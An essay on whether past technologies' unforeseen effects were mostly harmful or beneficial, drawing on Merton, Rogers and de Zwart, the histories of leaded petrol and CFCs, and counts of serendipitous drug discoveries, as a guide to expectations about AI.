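# Unanticipated Harms and Benefits of New Technologies: What the Historical Record Implies for AI

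## The question, and what counts as an unanticipated consequence

An unanticipated consequence is an effect of an action, harmful or beneficial, that the people who took the action did not foresee. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term in 1936, and social scientists have since collected many examples, many of them involving new technologies. The usual examples are leaded petrol and CFCs (the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer) for harm, and accidental discoveries in medicine for benefit.

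Artificial intelligence is the latest technology that people compare with earlier ones, whether they see it as a risk, a transformation or more of the same, the three views that *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares. AI will almost certainly have effects that nobody has thought of yet. The question is whether past experience gives any reason to expect those effects to be mostly bad or mostly good. Nobody can answer it by listing the effects, because anyone who could list them would have foreseen them. An answer has to rely on the track record of earlier technologies and a few general arguments about why foresight fails.

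### Reasoning from a track record

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering the evidence specific to the case. People often set a prior by counting what happened in similar cases.

Suppose a chemical firm has sold 200 different solvents, and 12 of them had an effect that nobody at the firm foresaw. The effect was harmful in nine cases and useful in three. The firm now plans to sell another solvent. The 200 earlier solvents are the reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to the new one to learn from. The number 200 is also the denominator, the number of cases in which a surprise could have occurred, whether or not one did. Twelve surprises in 200 cases give a base rate of 6%, and nine harmful surprises out of twelve give a harmful share of 75%. A manager who knows nothing else about the new solvent should put the chance of a surprise at about 6% and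 expect any surprise to be more likely harmful than useful. The manager then has an asymmetric prior, which means expecting unforeseen effects to lean in a particular direction before anyone knows what they are.

Now suppose that 40 of the 200 solvents contained chlorine, and that these 40 account for eight of the twelve surprises, seven of them harmful. The base rate of surprises is then 20% among chlorinated solvents and 2.5% among the other 160, where only half the surprises were harmful. If the new solvent contains chlorine, the narrower class looks like the better guide. But the new solvent may also have a new use and come from a new process, and each further restriction leaves fewer cases to count. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem, and it has no general solution. The problem is severe for AI, because "new technologies", "software" and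 "things that act on their own" are all defensible classes and may well give different answers.

A journalist who remembers five solvent scandals is in a worse position than the manager, because the journalist does not know about the 195 other products or the three useful surprises and so cannot calculate either a base rate or a harmful share. Most arguments about technology in general start from roughly the journalist's position. Everett Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, a standard textbook on how new products and practices spread, complained that researchers had concentrated on who adopts an innovation and neglected the effects of adoption. He thought that agencies promoting innovations assumed the effects would be good. According to an abstract reproduced in the blog post *Unintended consequences*, Sveiby and colleagues later surveyed authors on why so little research on undesirable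 effects existed. The top factors were researchers' bias towards innovation and the vested interests of their funders. So academic studies of innovation may undercount harms while popular lists of disasters overcount them, and we have no reason to think these errors cancel out.

Someone who trusts none of these counts may prefer to start with no presumption either way, and there is a respectable argument for doing so. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that if we have no evidence about which of two options would set off some remote chain of good or bad events, it is reasonable to treat the two possibilities as equally likely. The unforeseeable effects then drop out of the comparison. For a technology, this would mean that the unknown effects of releasing it and of holding it back cancel in expectation. Greaves limits the argument to what she calls simple cluelessness.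 In complex cases, there are reasons to expect the unforeseen effects to favour one option, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no agreed way to weigh them, so the argument does not apply. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a short reply, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Either way, Greaves's argument can't settle the matter for AI, because it applies only when there is no relevant evidence, and both sides of the AI dispute say that the past supplies some.

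### Three claims that people run together

People who say "new technologies always bring nasty surprises" may mean that harmful surprises are more frequent than beneficial ones, or that harmful surprises do more damage in total than beneficial ones do good. When they say it about AI, they also assume that AI's surprises will resemble past ones. Evidence for any one of these three claims does little to support the other two.

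Most of a technology's surprises can be good even if their total effect is harmful, and vice versa. Suppose a technology has ten surprises (the numbers are again invented), nine of which save a thousand lives each while the tenth kills 20,000 people. Ninety per cent of the surprises are good, but together they result in a net loss of 11,000 lives. If the effects were reversed, ninety per cent would be harmful, but the net result would be 11,000 lives saved. Resemblance also matters, because even a perfect count of past surprises would be of little use if AI differs from solvents and tractors in whatever produced them.

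Rogers is the writer to cite for the claim about frequency. He generalises that when an innovation has effects people did not anticipate, those effects are usually indirect and undesirable too, whereas the effects they did anticipate are usually direct and desirable. This pattern follows partly from his definitions. He defines anticipated consequences as changes that the members of a social system both recognise and intend, and unanticipated consequences as changes that they neither recognise nor intend. People seldom intend what they think is bad for them, so "anticipated" and "desirable" will coincide even without evidence from cases. A harm that people foresaw but did not want fits neither definition. The other half of the generalisation, that unanticipated effects tend to be undesirable, is an empirical claim. The chapter supports it mainly with one vivid case study, which Rogers chose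 because it illustrates the point. The claim may be true, but a case chosen that way can't show what usually happens.

### Merton's paper

Merton was more careful on this point half a century earlier. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) he warned readers not to equate the unforeseen with the unwelcome: "undesired effects are not always undesirable effects". The most famous unplanned effect in social theory, Adam Smith's invisible hand, is benign: people pursuing their own gain serve the public without meaning to. The economist Albert Hirschman remarked in 1991 that people had come to treat "unintended" effects as "undesired" ones, despite Merton's warning.

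Merton also saw two problems of method, and both of them come up in nearly every technological case.

One difficulty is causal imputation, which means deciding how far an outcome is a consequence of the action. Rogers describes the introduction of irrigation wells in Pakistan and Bangladesh. In Pakistan, large landowners bought wells and grew richer, and poor farmers fell further behind them. In Bangladesh, where farms averaged only an acre or two, village cooperatives bought the wells and supplied every member, and farm incomes roughly doubled. The study that Rogers relies on concluded that social structure, not the well, determined who gained. The Pakistani evidence alone would justify including "irrigation wells widened inequality" in a list of harmful surprises, but when both countries are considered, the inequality seems to have more to do with land ownership.

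The other problem is finding out what the actor intended, because people may claim afterwards to have intended whatever happened. Merton's example is a horseman who falls off his horse and says he was simply dismounting. A company has good reason to say that it planned a profitable extra use of its product, or that nobody could have known the product would poison a river. Such claims remove benefits from the list of unanticipated consequences and add harms to it, so a list based on what people said afterwards will make these consequences look worse than they were. Scientists who enjoy telling stories of lucky accidents bias it in the opposite direction, but it is hard to say how strongly.

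Merton thought formally organised action was easier to study than individual choices, because organisations usually write down their purposes and procedures. For example, an application to sell a drug names the disease it is meant to treat, but the millions of people who buy a telephone don't write down what they expect from it.

### Five ways to fail to see what is coming

The longest part of the paper sets out why people fail to anticipate. Merton names five sources, and each has technological examples.

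The most obvious source of unanticipated consequences is ignorance. Knowledge is incomplete, and acquiring more takes time and effort that people reasonably spend elsewhere. Sami reindeer herders in northern Finland took up the snowmobile for faster transport, which it provided. According to Rogers, they could not have anticipated its disastrous effect on reindeer raising or the unemployment that followed. Some later writers treat complexity as a separate source. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists it alongside ignorance. The distinction is useful because a person can know every part of a system and still fail to work out how the parts will interact. Research helps with both, up to a limit. *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology*, an ethics text from Santa Clara University, holds that more knowledge can reduce unanticipated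 consequences but never eliminate them.

Error differs from ignorance because the person in error believes something false. For Merton, the typical error is to assume that what worked before will work again. A case study that Rogers relies on is a good example. The Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people in Australia, used stone axes that only men could own. Women and children did most of the work with the axes and had to borrow them from fathers, husbands or uncles. Men obtained the axe heads by trading spears at seasonal gatherings. Missionaries then gave steel axes to men, women and children, expecting people to use them much as they had used the stone ones and to live better as a result. The steel axes cut better, but elders now had to borrow from women and younger men, trading partnerships broke down, interest in the gatherings declined, and some men prostituted their wives and daughters in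 exchange for the use of an axe. In Rogers's terms, the missionaries understood the tool's form and function but were wrong about its meaning.

Merton's third source is the "imperious immediacy of interest", when someone wants the immediate result so much that they do not consider further consequences. In the mid-twentieth century, for example, agricultural advisers wanted farmers to adopt new seeds and fertilisers. Persuading one farmer with a hundred acres produced the same extra harvest as persuading a hundred farmers with an acre each, and took far less effort, so advisers went to the big farms. The gap between rich and poor farmers widened. According to Rogers, most agencies became fully aware of this only in the early 1970s.

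Basic values can have the same effect, because a person who thinks an action is right in itself may feel no need to ask what else it will lead to. According to Education Week (2017), something similar happened with the founders of the big technology companies, who meant to build community and give every individual a voice, and did not consider bullying or fake news.

Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it is about. Before 2000, programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Firms and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. People still disagree about how many failures the repairs prevented. The same dispute can arise over any warning that people act on, because a harm they prevented looks much like a false alarm afterwards.

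Of these five sources, ignorance by itself seems neutral, since what people don't know could be a benefit as easily as a harm. Interest and values bias the search for consequences. Someone who wants to go ahead will search hard for benefits and stop looking before finding all the drawbacks, so the consequences they miss should lean towards harm. I think this is the best general argument for an asymmetric prior, and it doesn't depend on lists of famous disasters.

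The argument is weaker where a technology has determined critics, because they search for drawbacks as hard as promoters search for benefits. AI has many such critics. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a list of risks that already includes concentration of power, reckless competition between developers, environmental damage, unreliable systems and decisions that nobody can explain. None of these harms would count as unanticipated if it occurred.

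### Unintended is not the same as unanticipated

Merton's 1936 paper used the word "unanticipated" throughout. In his later work he used "unintended" as a synonym, and most social scientists followed him. The political scientist Frank de Zwart, who traced the change in 2015, found about 110,000 results on Google Scholar for "unintended consequences" and about 15,100 for "unanticipated consequences". He argued that whether a consequence is intended and whether it is anticipated are separate questions, and he combined them in a two-by-two table. The version here adds a painkiller as the example.

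| | Anticipated | Unanticipated |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | The drug relieves pain | Empty: nobody can aim at an effect without having it in mind |
| **Unintended** | The drug causes nausea, as its maker knew it would in some patients | The drug has an effect that neither its maker nor the doctor foresaw |

The nausea is an unintended but anticipated consequence. Nobody wanted it, but the maker and the doctor foresaw it and accepted it for the sake of the pain relief. De Zwart calls such effects "permitted outcomes". His main example is China's one-child policy. By 2010 there were 118 boys born for every 100 girls. He cites research by Susan Greenhalgh which found that officials had foreseen the imbalance and suppressed discussion of it. Yet scholars commonly describe it as an unintended consequence, implying that it surprised the government.

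Writing about technology often confuses unintended consequences with unanticipated ones. The encyclopedia entry *Unintended Consequences* defines side effects as unanticipated, but the side effects printed on a medicine's leaflet are anticipated. Education Week moves within two sentences from what the inventors of television and social media "did not intend" to what they "did not consider", and offers no evidence for the second claim. De Zwart suggests that the confusion lasts because it suits both analysts, who look clever when they uncover something nobody foresaw, and decision-makers, who would rather appear ignorant than admit that they knew.

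Treating "unintended" as a synonym for "unanticipated" makes any list of surprises longer, and it adds mostly harms. Companies turn the benefits they foresee into selling points, so nobody later calls those benefits unintended, while harms they foresee and accept are still called unintended. Suppose a list of twenty "unintended consequences" contains sixteen harms and four benefits, and a historian finds that the makers foresaw ten of the harms and none of the benefits. Only ten of the consequences were unanticipated, and six of those were harms, so the harmful share drops from 80% to 60%.

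The ten foreseen harms still matter as evidence that people go ahead despite warnings, which may be the more worrying lesson for AI. But that lesson is about incentives, and better forecasting would not have prevented those harms.

### Unforeseen by whom, when, and in what detail?

De Zwart's table lists each effect as either anticipated or unanticipated. Real cases are rarely that clear, and three questions help to classify them.

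Some people may anticipate an effect of a technology that others do not. The definition refers to the people who took the action, but a technology has inventors, manufacturers, regulators and buyers, who know different things. The Old Order Amish in the United States refuse tractors because they expect tractors to bring larger farms, less need for farm labour and dependence on outside businesses. A neighbouring farmer who bought a tractor may have expected none of this. If only an outsider warned of an effect and the manufacturer never heard the warning, the effect was foreseeable but the manufacturer did not anticipate it.

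Whether an effect counts as unanticipated depends on the date at which we judge it. In 1983 Rogers wrote that home computers and electronic banking might expose private finances, and that some people feared data banks would pass records of their purchases to employers or the authorities. A loss of privacy through computers may have surprised the engineers who built the first transistors, but it would not have surprised anyone who had read a textbook on innovation in the 1980s. An unanticipated effect can become a permitted outcome once the warnings have reached the people who keep selling the product. The date that matters most is the last one at which somebody could still have changed course without too much expense or disruption.

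Whether a consequence was anticipated depends on how closely a prediction has to match the outcome. Rogers worried about an employer learning of a bank overdraft, but he did not describe advertising systems that infer a person's habits from their browsing, so he foresaw the modern problem only if a loose match is enough. Both sides can exploit this by choosing a standard so vague that everything was foreseen or so strict that nothing was. The university course text *Unanticipated and Unintended Consequences* gives an AI example. OpenAI released ChatGPT knowing that it sometimes made up false statements, so the falsehoods were a permitted outcome, but the company may not have expected to have to defend itself in a defamation suit over them.

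Deciding how detailed a prediction must be to count as anticipation will get harder for AI, because software now produces predictions of harm in bulk. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several such tools, including AHA!, which uses language models to write examples of how a system's failures could hurt particular groups, and Farsight, which retrieves reports of past incidents that resemble the application a developer is building. *RiskLens* itself ranks past incidents by how well they match a new product's features. With thousands of generated harms on file, at least one will resemble almost anything that later happens. A fair test of whether a harm was anticipated is whether the warning was specific enough to act on and stood out from the rest.

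### A scoring table

We can ask the same few questions about every case, whether the effect was harmful or beneficial. The right-hand column shows the scores for the steel axes.

| Question | What to record | Steel axes among the Yir Yoront |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen by whom? | Who predicted the effect, when, and how specifically | Not by the missionaries; Rogers mentions no one else who did |
| Good or bad? | The direction of the effect, and for whom | Bad for elders and for the women whom men prostituted; mixed for younger men, who gained standing |
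| Size | Deaths, money, people affected, or the nearest available measure | One small society, most of whose institutions were affected |
| Reversible? | Whether anyone undid the effect or could have, and at what cost | Unclear; stone axes disappeared quickly and the trade in them declined |
| Denominator known? | Whether anyone has counted the comparable cases with no surprise | No; Rogers chose the case as an illustration |

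## Leaded petrol and CFCs: how unforeseen the standard harms were

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, helped create both of the products whose harms people cite most often. In the early 1920s he found that a lead compound made petrol engines run smoothly, and around 1930 his team developed the CFC refrigerants. Because both cases involve the same man and employer, they are weaker evidence about technology in general than two unrelated cases would be. They also differ greatly on the first question in the table, who foresaw the effect. Scientists warned about lead in petrol before it went on sale, whereas CFCs had been in use for about forty years before anyone explained how they could damage the ozone layer.

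### Why General Motors put lead in petrol

A petrol engine gets more work out of its fuel if the piston compresses the fuel and air more tightly before the spark. In the 1920s the obstacle was "knock". Under high compression, ordinary petrol burns far too fast, which makes a hammering noise and can damage the engine. Midgley's superior, Charles Kettering, described the search for a cure to a meeting of officials, doctors and industrialists in Washington, transcribed in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925). Iodine stopped the knock, and fuels containing alcohol or aromatic compounds did not knock either. Tetraethyl lead, a molecule with one lead atom and four ethyl groups, worked at about three cubic centimetres per gallon and promised to be very cheap.

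Alcohol was the obvious alternative to lead. As Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (2013), Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on a blend containing 30% alcohol and praised it for burning cleanly. But alcohol made from crop waste would cost two dollars a gallon. By April 1925, the companies had invested in lead plants, and Midgley and Kettering were denying that scientists knew of any alternative.

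The developers got the benefits they were looking for. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive for General Motors and Standard Oil, told the conference that a gallon of leaded petrol would go perhaps 50% further, and eventually twice as far. A naval officer said it was the only satisfactory aviation fuel the Navy had.

### The warnings

Lead had long been known to be poisonous. A Greek physician in the Roman army wrote in the first century that it "makes the mind give way". The body handles lead much as it handles calcium, so lead builds up in bone, returns to the blood over many years and disrupts the calcium signals that nerve cells depend on. High doses cause convulsions, coma and death. Lower doses cause no obvious symptoms, but they reduce children's intelligence and attention, and in adults they raise blood pressure and damage the kidneys. *Relation of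 blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, concludes that no level is safe.

Tetraethyl lead is more dangerous to handle than ordinary lead, because it passes through the skin and quickly affects the brain. An engine turns it into a dust of ordinary lead compounds, which act slowly. The companies could therefore argue that danger to factory workers proved nothing about danger to the public.

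In October 1922, William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the Public Health Service that lead oxide dust would probably hang low over busy streets, according to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985). One of the Service's directors opposed an investigation, which might take a year, and thought ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. The Surgeon General then asked the chairman of DuPont, which was to make the additive, whether anyone had considered public health. Midgley replied that the matter had received serious thought, though nobody had any experimental data, and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

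In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers in the lead unit at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Men at a DuPont plant had already named their building the House of the Butterflies because poisoned workmates hallucinated insects and snatched at them. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines reported finding no danger to the public. General Motors had paid for the research, and the Bureau's contract gave the Ethyl company the right to approve any publication.

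Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, made the most quoted prediction. He said conditions would worsen so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* traces the prediction to a speech on 21 April 1925, though histories often place it at the Washington conference a month later.

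### One day in Washington

The conference met on 20 May 1925 and finished before six in the evening. Some of its best evidence came from an accident in the industry's own research. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who worked with the companies, had painted leaded petrol on guinea pigs and found almost as much lead in the untreated animals as in the treated ones. He said that dust from old cans of the additive stored in the same room had spoiled the experiment. Henderson thought the accident fairly illustrated what to expect wherever such a material was lying about.

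Alice Hamilton of Harvard, one of the country's leading authorities on lead, said she knew of no lead trade that was entirely safe. A factory could take precautions, she said, but "how are you going to control the whole country?" She asked the chemists to find a substitute, as British chemists had done in wartime when a solvent used on aircraft killed 12 workers. Howard answered that the additive was an "apparent gift of God" and that only proven facts, not fears, could justify abandoning it.

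Rosner and Markowitz report that most of the public health professionals wanted strong evidence of actual harm before any ban, and sided with neither Henderson nor Hamilton. The president of the American Public Health Association said that city health statistics contained nothing to justify a ban. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that if leaded petrol were dangerous, 27 months of sales should already have produced some poisonings. Few people knew that he was also a paid consultant to Ethyl.

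Nobody at the conference could have stopped sales. The Surgeon General had no legal power over petrol, and Henderson pointed out that the government would have had it if petrol were a food. Ethyl had already suspended sales voluntarily. The delegates endorsed the suspension and asked for a committee of seven experts and a publicly funded investigation.

The committee examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported after seven months that it saw "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic diseases "of a less obvious character", and it urged Congress to pay for further studies. Those public studies never took place. Ethyl and scientists it employed did the later research, with Kehoe as the leading authority.

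### How the evidence changed

Kehoe compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with other men at the same plant, and later with farmers in a remote Mexican village. He found lead in all of them and concluded that it was natural and, at those levels, harmless. But his control groups were also contaminated, a mistake he had already made with guinea pigs.

The geochemist Clair Patterson exposed the mistake. He was measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth, but stray lead kept getting into his samples, and he asked where it came from. Using old ice from Greenland, ancient remains and fish from the deep Pacific, he and his colleagues estimated that modern people carried some 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. The journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's 1965 paper, and Kehoe recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it.

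In 1979 the physician Herbert Needleman and his colleagues compared the lead in children's milk teeth with their intelligence. Children with more lead scored about five IQ points lower on average. Industry dismissed this as small, but if IQ has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a five-point drop in the mean raises the share of children scoring below 70 from 2.3% to 4.8% and cuts the share above 130 from 2.3% to 1%. Needleman co-wrote the 2013 history, which is therefore partly his account of a dispute he was part of, though later research has supported him on the main point.

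Lead began to leave American petrol partly because General Motors decided in 1970 to fit catalytic converters, which lead ruins. The Environmental Protection Agency added a separate rule in 1973 to protect health, and the additive makers fought it in court and lost. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in American petrol fell by half and average blood lead by 37%. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

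In 2022, Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of people alive in the United States in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or an average of 2.6 points each. They took blood lead levels from national surveys for 1976 onwards, inferred earlier levels from the amount of leaded petrol Americans burned, and used published studies to convert blood lead into IQ. The total is better evidence of the scale of the harm than of its exact size. It is least certain for the years before 1976, and it relies on studies that had to separate the effect of lead from the effects of poverty. It also includes some lead from paint and pipes, but leaves out heart disease and every other country.

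Some people foresaw the general harm of leaded petrol, but mostly not the harm from low doses. Clark's warning was specific enough to act on. It identified the substance, the place and the route into the body, and it reached the company before sales began. Neither Clark nor Henderson predicted that children with no symptoms would lose a few IQ points each, although the committee came fairly close when it mentioned less obvious diseases. De Zwart's table has no obvious place for Midgley, who received the warning and apparently did not believe it.

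### CFCs and the ozone layer

Refrigerators of the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and a leak could poison a household. Midgley's team wanted a refrigerant that was neither toxic nor flammable. In 1930 he demonstrated the CFC they had developed to fellow chemists by inhaling it and blowing out a candle with it. The demonstration was honest, because CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground and people can safely breathe small amounts. The same stability made them useful in spray cans, foams and asthma inhalers, which Midgley's team had probably not planned.

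It also allowed the gas to drift unchanged into the stratosphere, the layer of air where ozone absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet light. There the ultraviolet is strong enough to break a CFC molecule and release a chlorine atom (Cl). The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), and a free oxygen atom then releases the chlorine:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Adding the two steps gives O₃ + O → 2O₂. The chlorine comes out unchanged and can react again. A gas present in tiny amounts could therefore matter, because a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it from the cycle.

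Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this explanation in 1974. They calculated that CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, so the damage would continue for decades after production stopped. A year earlier James Lovelock, who had measured CFCs over the Atlantic and knew more than almost anyone about where the gas was, had written that they posed no conceivable hazard. Chemists in 1930 could hardly have done better, since they had neither his measurements nor the later work on catalytic reactions in the stratosphere.

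The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) accepts that CFCs took people by surprise, though it notes that some may think important clues were missed before 1974. It says the same of asbestos, yet dates the first credible warning about it to 1898. Authors evidently use "surprise" quite loosely, but the word is accurate for CFCs.

Even after 1974 the forecasts were wrong in an important way, because scientists expected ozone to thin gradually. In 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds that form in the polar winter. These reactions turn harmless chlorine compounds into chlorine gas, which the returning spring sunlight splits into atoms. Free oxygen atoms, which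 normally release chlorine from ClO, are scarce there in spring, but sunlight can also release it after two ClO molecules join.

The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, required cuts in CFC production, and later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues modelled what would have happened if production had grown by 3% a year. In their simulation, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. These percentages depend on the assumed growth, and some countries would surely have acted before 2065, so they are estimates of the effect of unlimited use rather than a forecast. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries keep to the treaty.

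### What the two cases say about forecasting

| Question | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen by whom? | Clark in 1922, Henderson and Hamilton by 1925; few foresaw harm without symptoms | Apparently nobody until the 1970s; the Antarctic hole surprised even specialists |
| Good or bad? | Bad, especially for children; the gains in fuel economy and power were expected | Bad, through more ultraviolet light; safer refrigeration was expected, some later uses probably not |
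| Size | About 824 million IQ points in the United States, from lead of all kinds | Some thousands of extra skin cancers over 50 years, according to the European Environment Agency |
| Reversible? | Blood lead fell quickly, but damage to children is mostly permanent | Largely, over most of a century; not for people who develop cancer |
| Denominator known? | No | No |

Better forecasting would have done little to prevent the harm from leaded petrol. Clark and Henderson had already predicted it, but they lacked an official with the power to act on their warnings and research funding that the industry did not control. The case is mainly evidence that people go ahead despite warnings, and only the effects of low doses count as unanticipated harms.

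It is easy to be unfair to the officials, though, because we remember Henderson for being right. Francis Patterson, a Pennsylvania official (not the geochemist Patterson), told the conference that lead paint and lead batteries were everywhere and that nobody had shown him a pedestrian poisoned by exhaust. Hayhurst wrote privately that the case against lead would apply equally to a "thousand and one other poisons" of modern life. Whether they should have believed Henderson depends partly on how often such warnings prove false. The European Environment Agency's second *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) took up that question by examining about 80 possible false alarms. Still, Henderson was warning about a familiar chemical. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous and that it accumulated in the body, and the companies planned to spread it along every street.

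CFCs are much better evidence than leaded petrol that a technology can do serious harm by a mechanism nobody knows about. No committee in 1930, however independent, could have listed ozone loss among the risks. It could perhaps have asked where a gas goes if nothing breaks it down, which requires no knowledge of ozone. But plenty of long-lasting substances do no comparable damage, and a rule against all of them would have kept toxic refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide in people's kitchens. A more modest rule, to keep measuring the gas as production grew, would not have allowed anyone to predict the harm, but it might have helped scientists discover it some years earlier.

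The harms of leaded petrol were foreseen, yet they took longer to regulate than those of CFCs. The first American health rule on lead in petrol came fifty-one years after Clark's letter, while the Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

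## How often major discoveries were unplanned

Penicillin and X-rays are the usual examples of unplanned benefits. People cite both as serendipity, which means finding something valuable while looking for something else or for nothing in particular. The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word in 1754, after a tale about three princes of Serendip who kept discovering things "which they were not in quest of". Merton and the sociologist Elinor Barber wrote a history of the word in 1958, according to a review by Heinze (2005), but it was published only in 2002, in Italian, and in 2004 in English.

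A count of serendipitous discoveries can show how often research brings benefits that nobody planned, which lists of disasters leave out. It can't show what share of unplanned outcomes were harmful, because serendipitous discoveries are good by definition.

### Four kinds of lucky discovery

Merton collected clippings and letters about lucky discoveries for decades. Ohid Yaqub, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, spent six months in Merton's archive and gathered 118 examples, eight of which he later dropped. *Serendipity* (Yaqub, 2016) sorts them by what the researchers were looking for and what kind of problem the discovery solved.

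| What the researchers were doing | What the discovery solved | Yaqub's name for it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on a particular problem | That problem, by an unexpected route | Mertonian | After ten years of trying to make rubber withstand heat, Charles Goodyear let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Working on a particular problem | A different problem | Walpolian | Investigators of a mustard gas explosion in 1943 noticed that soldiers' white blood cells had fallen, which led to chemotherapy |
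| Exploring, with no particular problem in mind | A problem people already had | Bushian | Constantin Fahlberg, studying the general properties of sugar, noticed a sweet taste on his hands and found saccharin |
| Exploring, with no particular problem in mind | A problem that arose later | Stephanian | In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted saw an electric current move a compass needle, years before anyone built a telegraph on that effect |

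Vannevar Bush, for whom the third type is named, drew up the plan for American science policy after the Second World War. He argued that governments shouldn't tie research to specific goals because so many useful results come from unexpected places. The economist Paula Stephan wrote of research "finding answers to questions not yet posed".

Yaqub also asked how people came to notice their discoveries. Sometimes a theory makes a result look odd, or an observer has the instruments or habits to see what others miss. In other cases, a spill or a dirty dish produces something new, or a colleague recognises what the discoverer can't explain. Yaqub thinks most discoveries need more than one of these.

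Mertonian discoveries shouldn't be counted as unanticipated benefits, because the researchers were seeking the benefit and only the route to it was unexpected. Goodyear, for example, wanted rubber that could stand heat, and he found it in a way he hadn't expected. Many counts of serendipity include such cases, so they overstate how often research produces a benefit that nobody was seeking.

### X-rays, penicillin and Viagra

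In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was preparing to repeat some experiments by William Crookes, who had passed electricity through glass tubes containing very little air. Röntgen noticed a glow and traced it to a new kind of radiation. Yaqub classes this discovery as Bushian, because Röntgen was tinkering rather than trying to solve a particular problem, and doctors had an immediate use for pictures of broken bones. But the type depends on which use we count. If we count airport baggage scanners, the discovery is Stephanian, because the need for them arose only later.

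Penicillin is harder to classify, and Yaqub doesn't assign it a type. In 1928 Alexander Fleming found that mould had got into a dish of staphylococcus bacteria and cleared a ring around itself. He wasn't looking for a drug in that dish, which suggests the Walpolian type. But some years earlier a drop from his runny nose had dissolved the bacteria in another dish. That accident led him to lysozyme, a natural substance that kills some bacteria, and made him alert to others. Over the whole decade, his work looks more like a search that succeeded by an unexpected route. Yaqub warns that a discovery can change type when a historian looks at a longer period.

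Turning Fleming's accidental discovery into a drug took both luck and deliberate search. The news article *From America to Viagra* (2016) recounts that Fleming gave up because the mould was laborious to purify and he doubted that it would work in people. In 1938 the biochemist Ernst Chain came across Fleming's paper. He isolated penicillin and tested it on mice and then on people, and Howard Florey helped to scale up production. The article treats Chain's find as lucky, but histories of the project usually describe him as searching the literature on substances that kill bacteria. Later a laboratory aide, Mary Hunt, spotted a mouldy cantaloupe at a fruit market. Its mould was 3,000 times as potent as Fleming's, according to Yaqub. Her find was also lucky, but her laboratory was already collecting moulds to find a better one.

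Viagra is a more recent case, and it is easier to classify because a clinical trial has a stated purpose. In the 1990s Pfizer was testing the drug for angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. It did little for angina, but the trials showed that it could treat erectile dysfunction. Yaqub calls this discovery Walpolian. It came before the drug was approved, unlike the new uses that doctors find for drugs already on sale.

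### Counting lucky drugs and discoveries

Stories like these can't show how common unplanned discoveries are. Sampat and Yaqub (2015) wrote in *Serendipity* that serendipity is "a hypothesis, not a fact". Several teams have tried to estimate how often it occurs.

*Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery* (Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson, 2012) estimates how many of the 1,437 approved drugs in a public database were discovered partly by luck. The researchers searched three books and one paper for stories of lucky discovery, and included a drug if chance had played a part and somebody had seen its significance. They found 84 such drugs, or 5.8% of the total. Of these, 31 began with an incident in a laboratory and 53 with an observation in patients. Adding 263 drugs that resemble one of the 84 chemically and treat the same condition raised the share to 24.1%. On this wider count, the share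 for cancer drugs was 35.2%, or 31 out of 88, but only 13 of the 31 came directly from a lucky event.

The lower figures are better estimates of how often drugs were discovered by luck. The higher figures measure how many of today's drugs descend from a lucky discovery, so they include derivatives that chemists made by deliberately modifying a molecule they already knew to work. Penicillin has 21 such derivatives on the list. The 5.8% figure may still be too low, since the team relied on only four sources and scientists don't always admit to luck.

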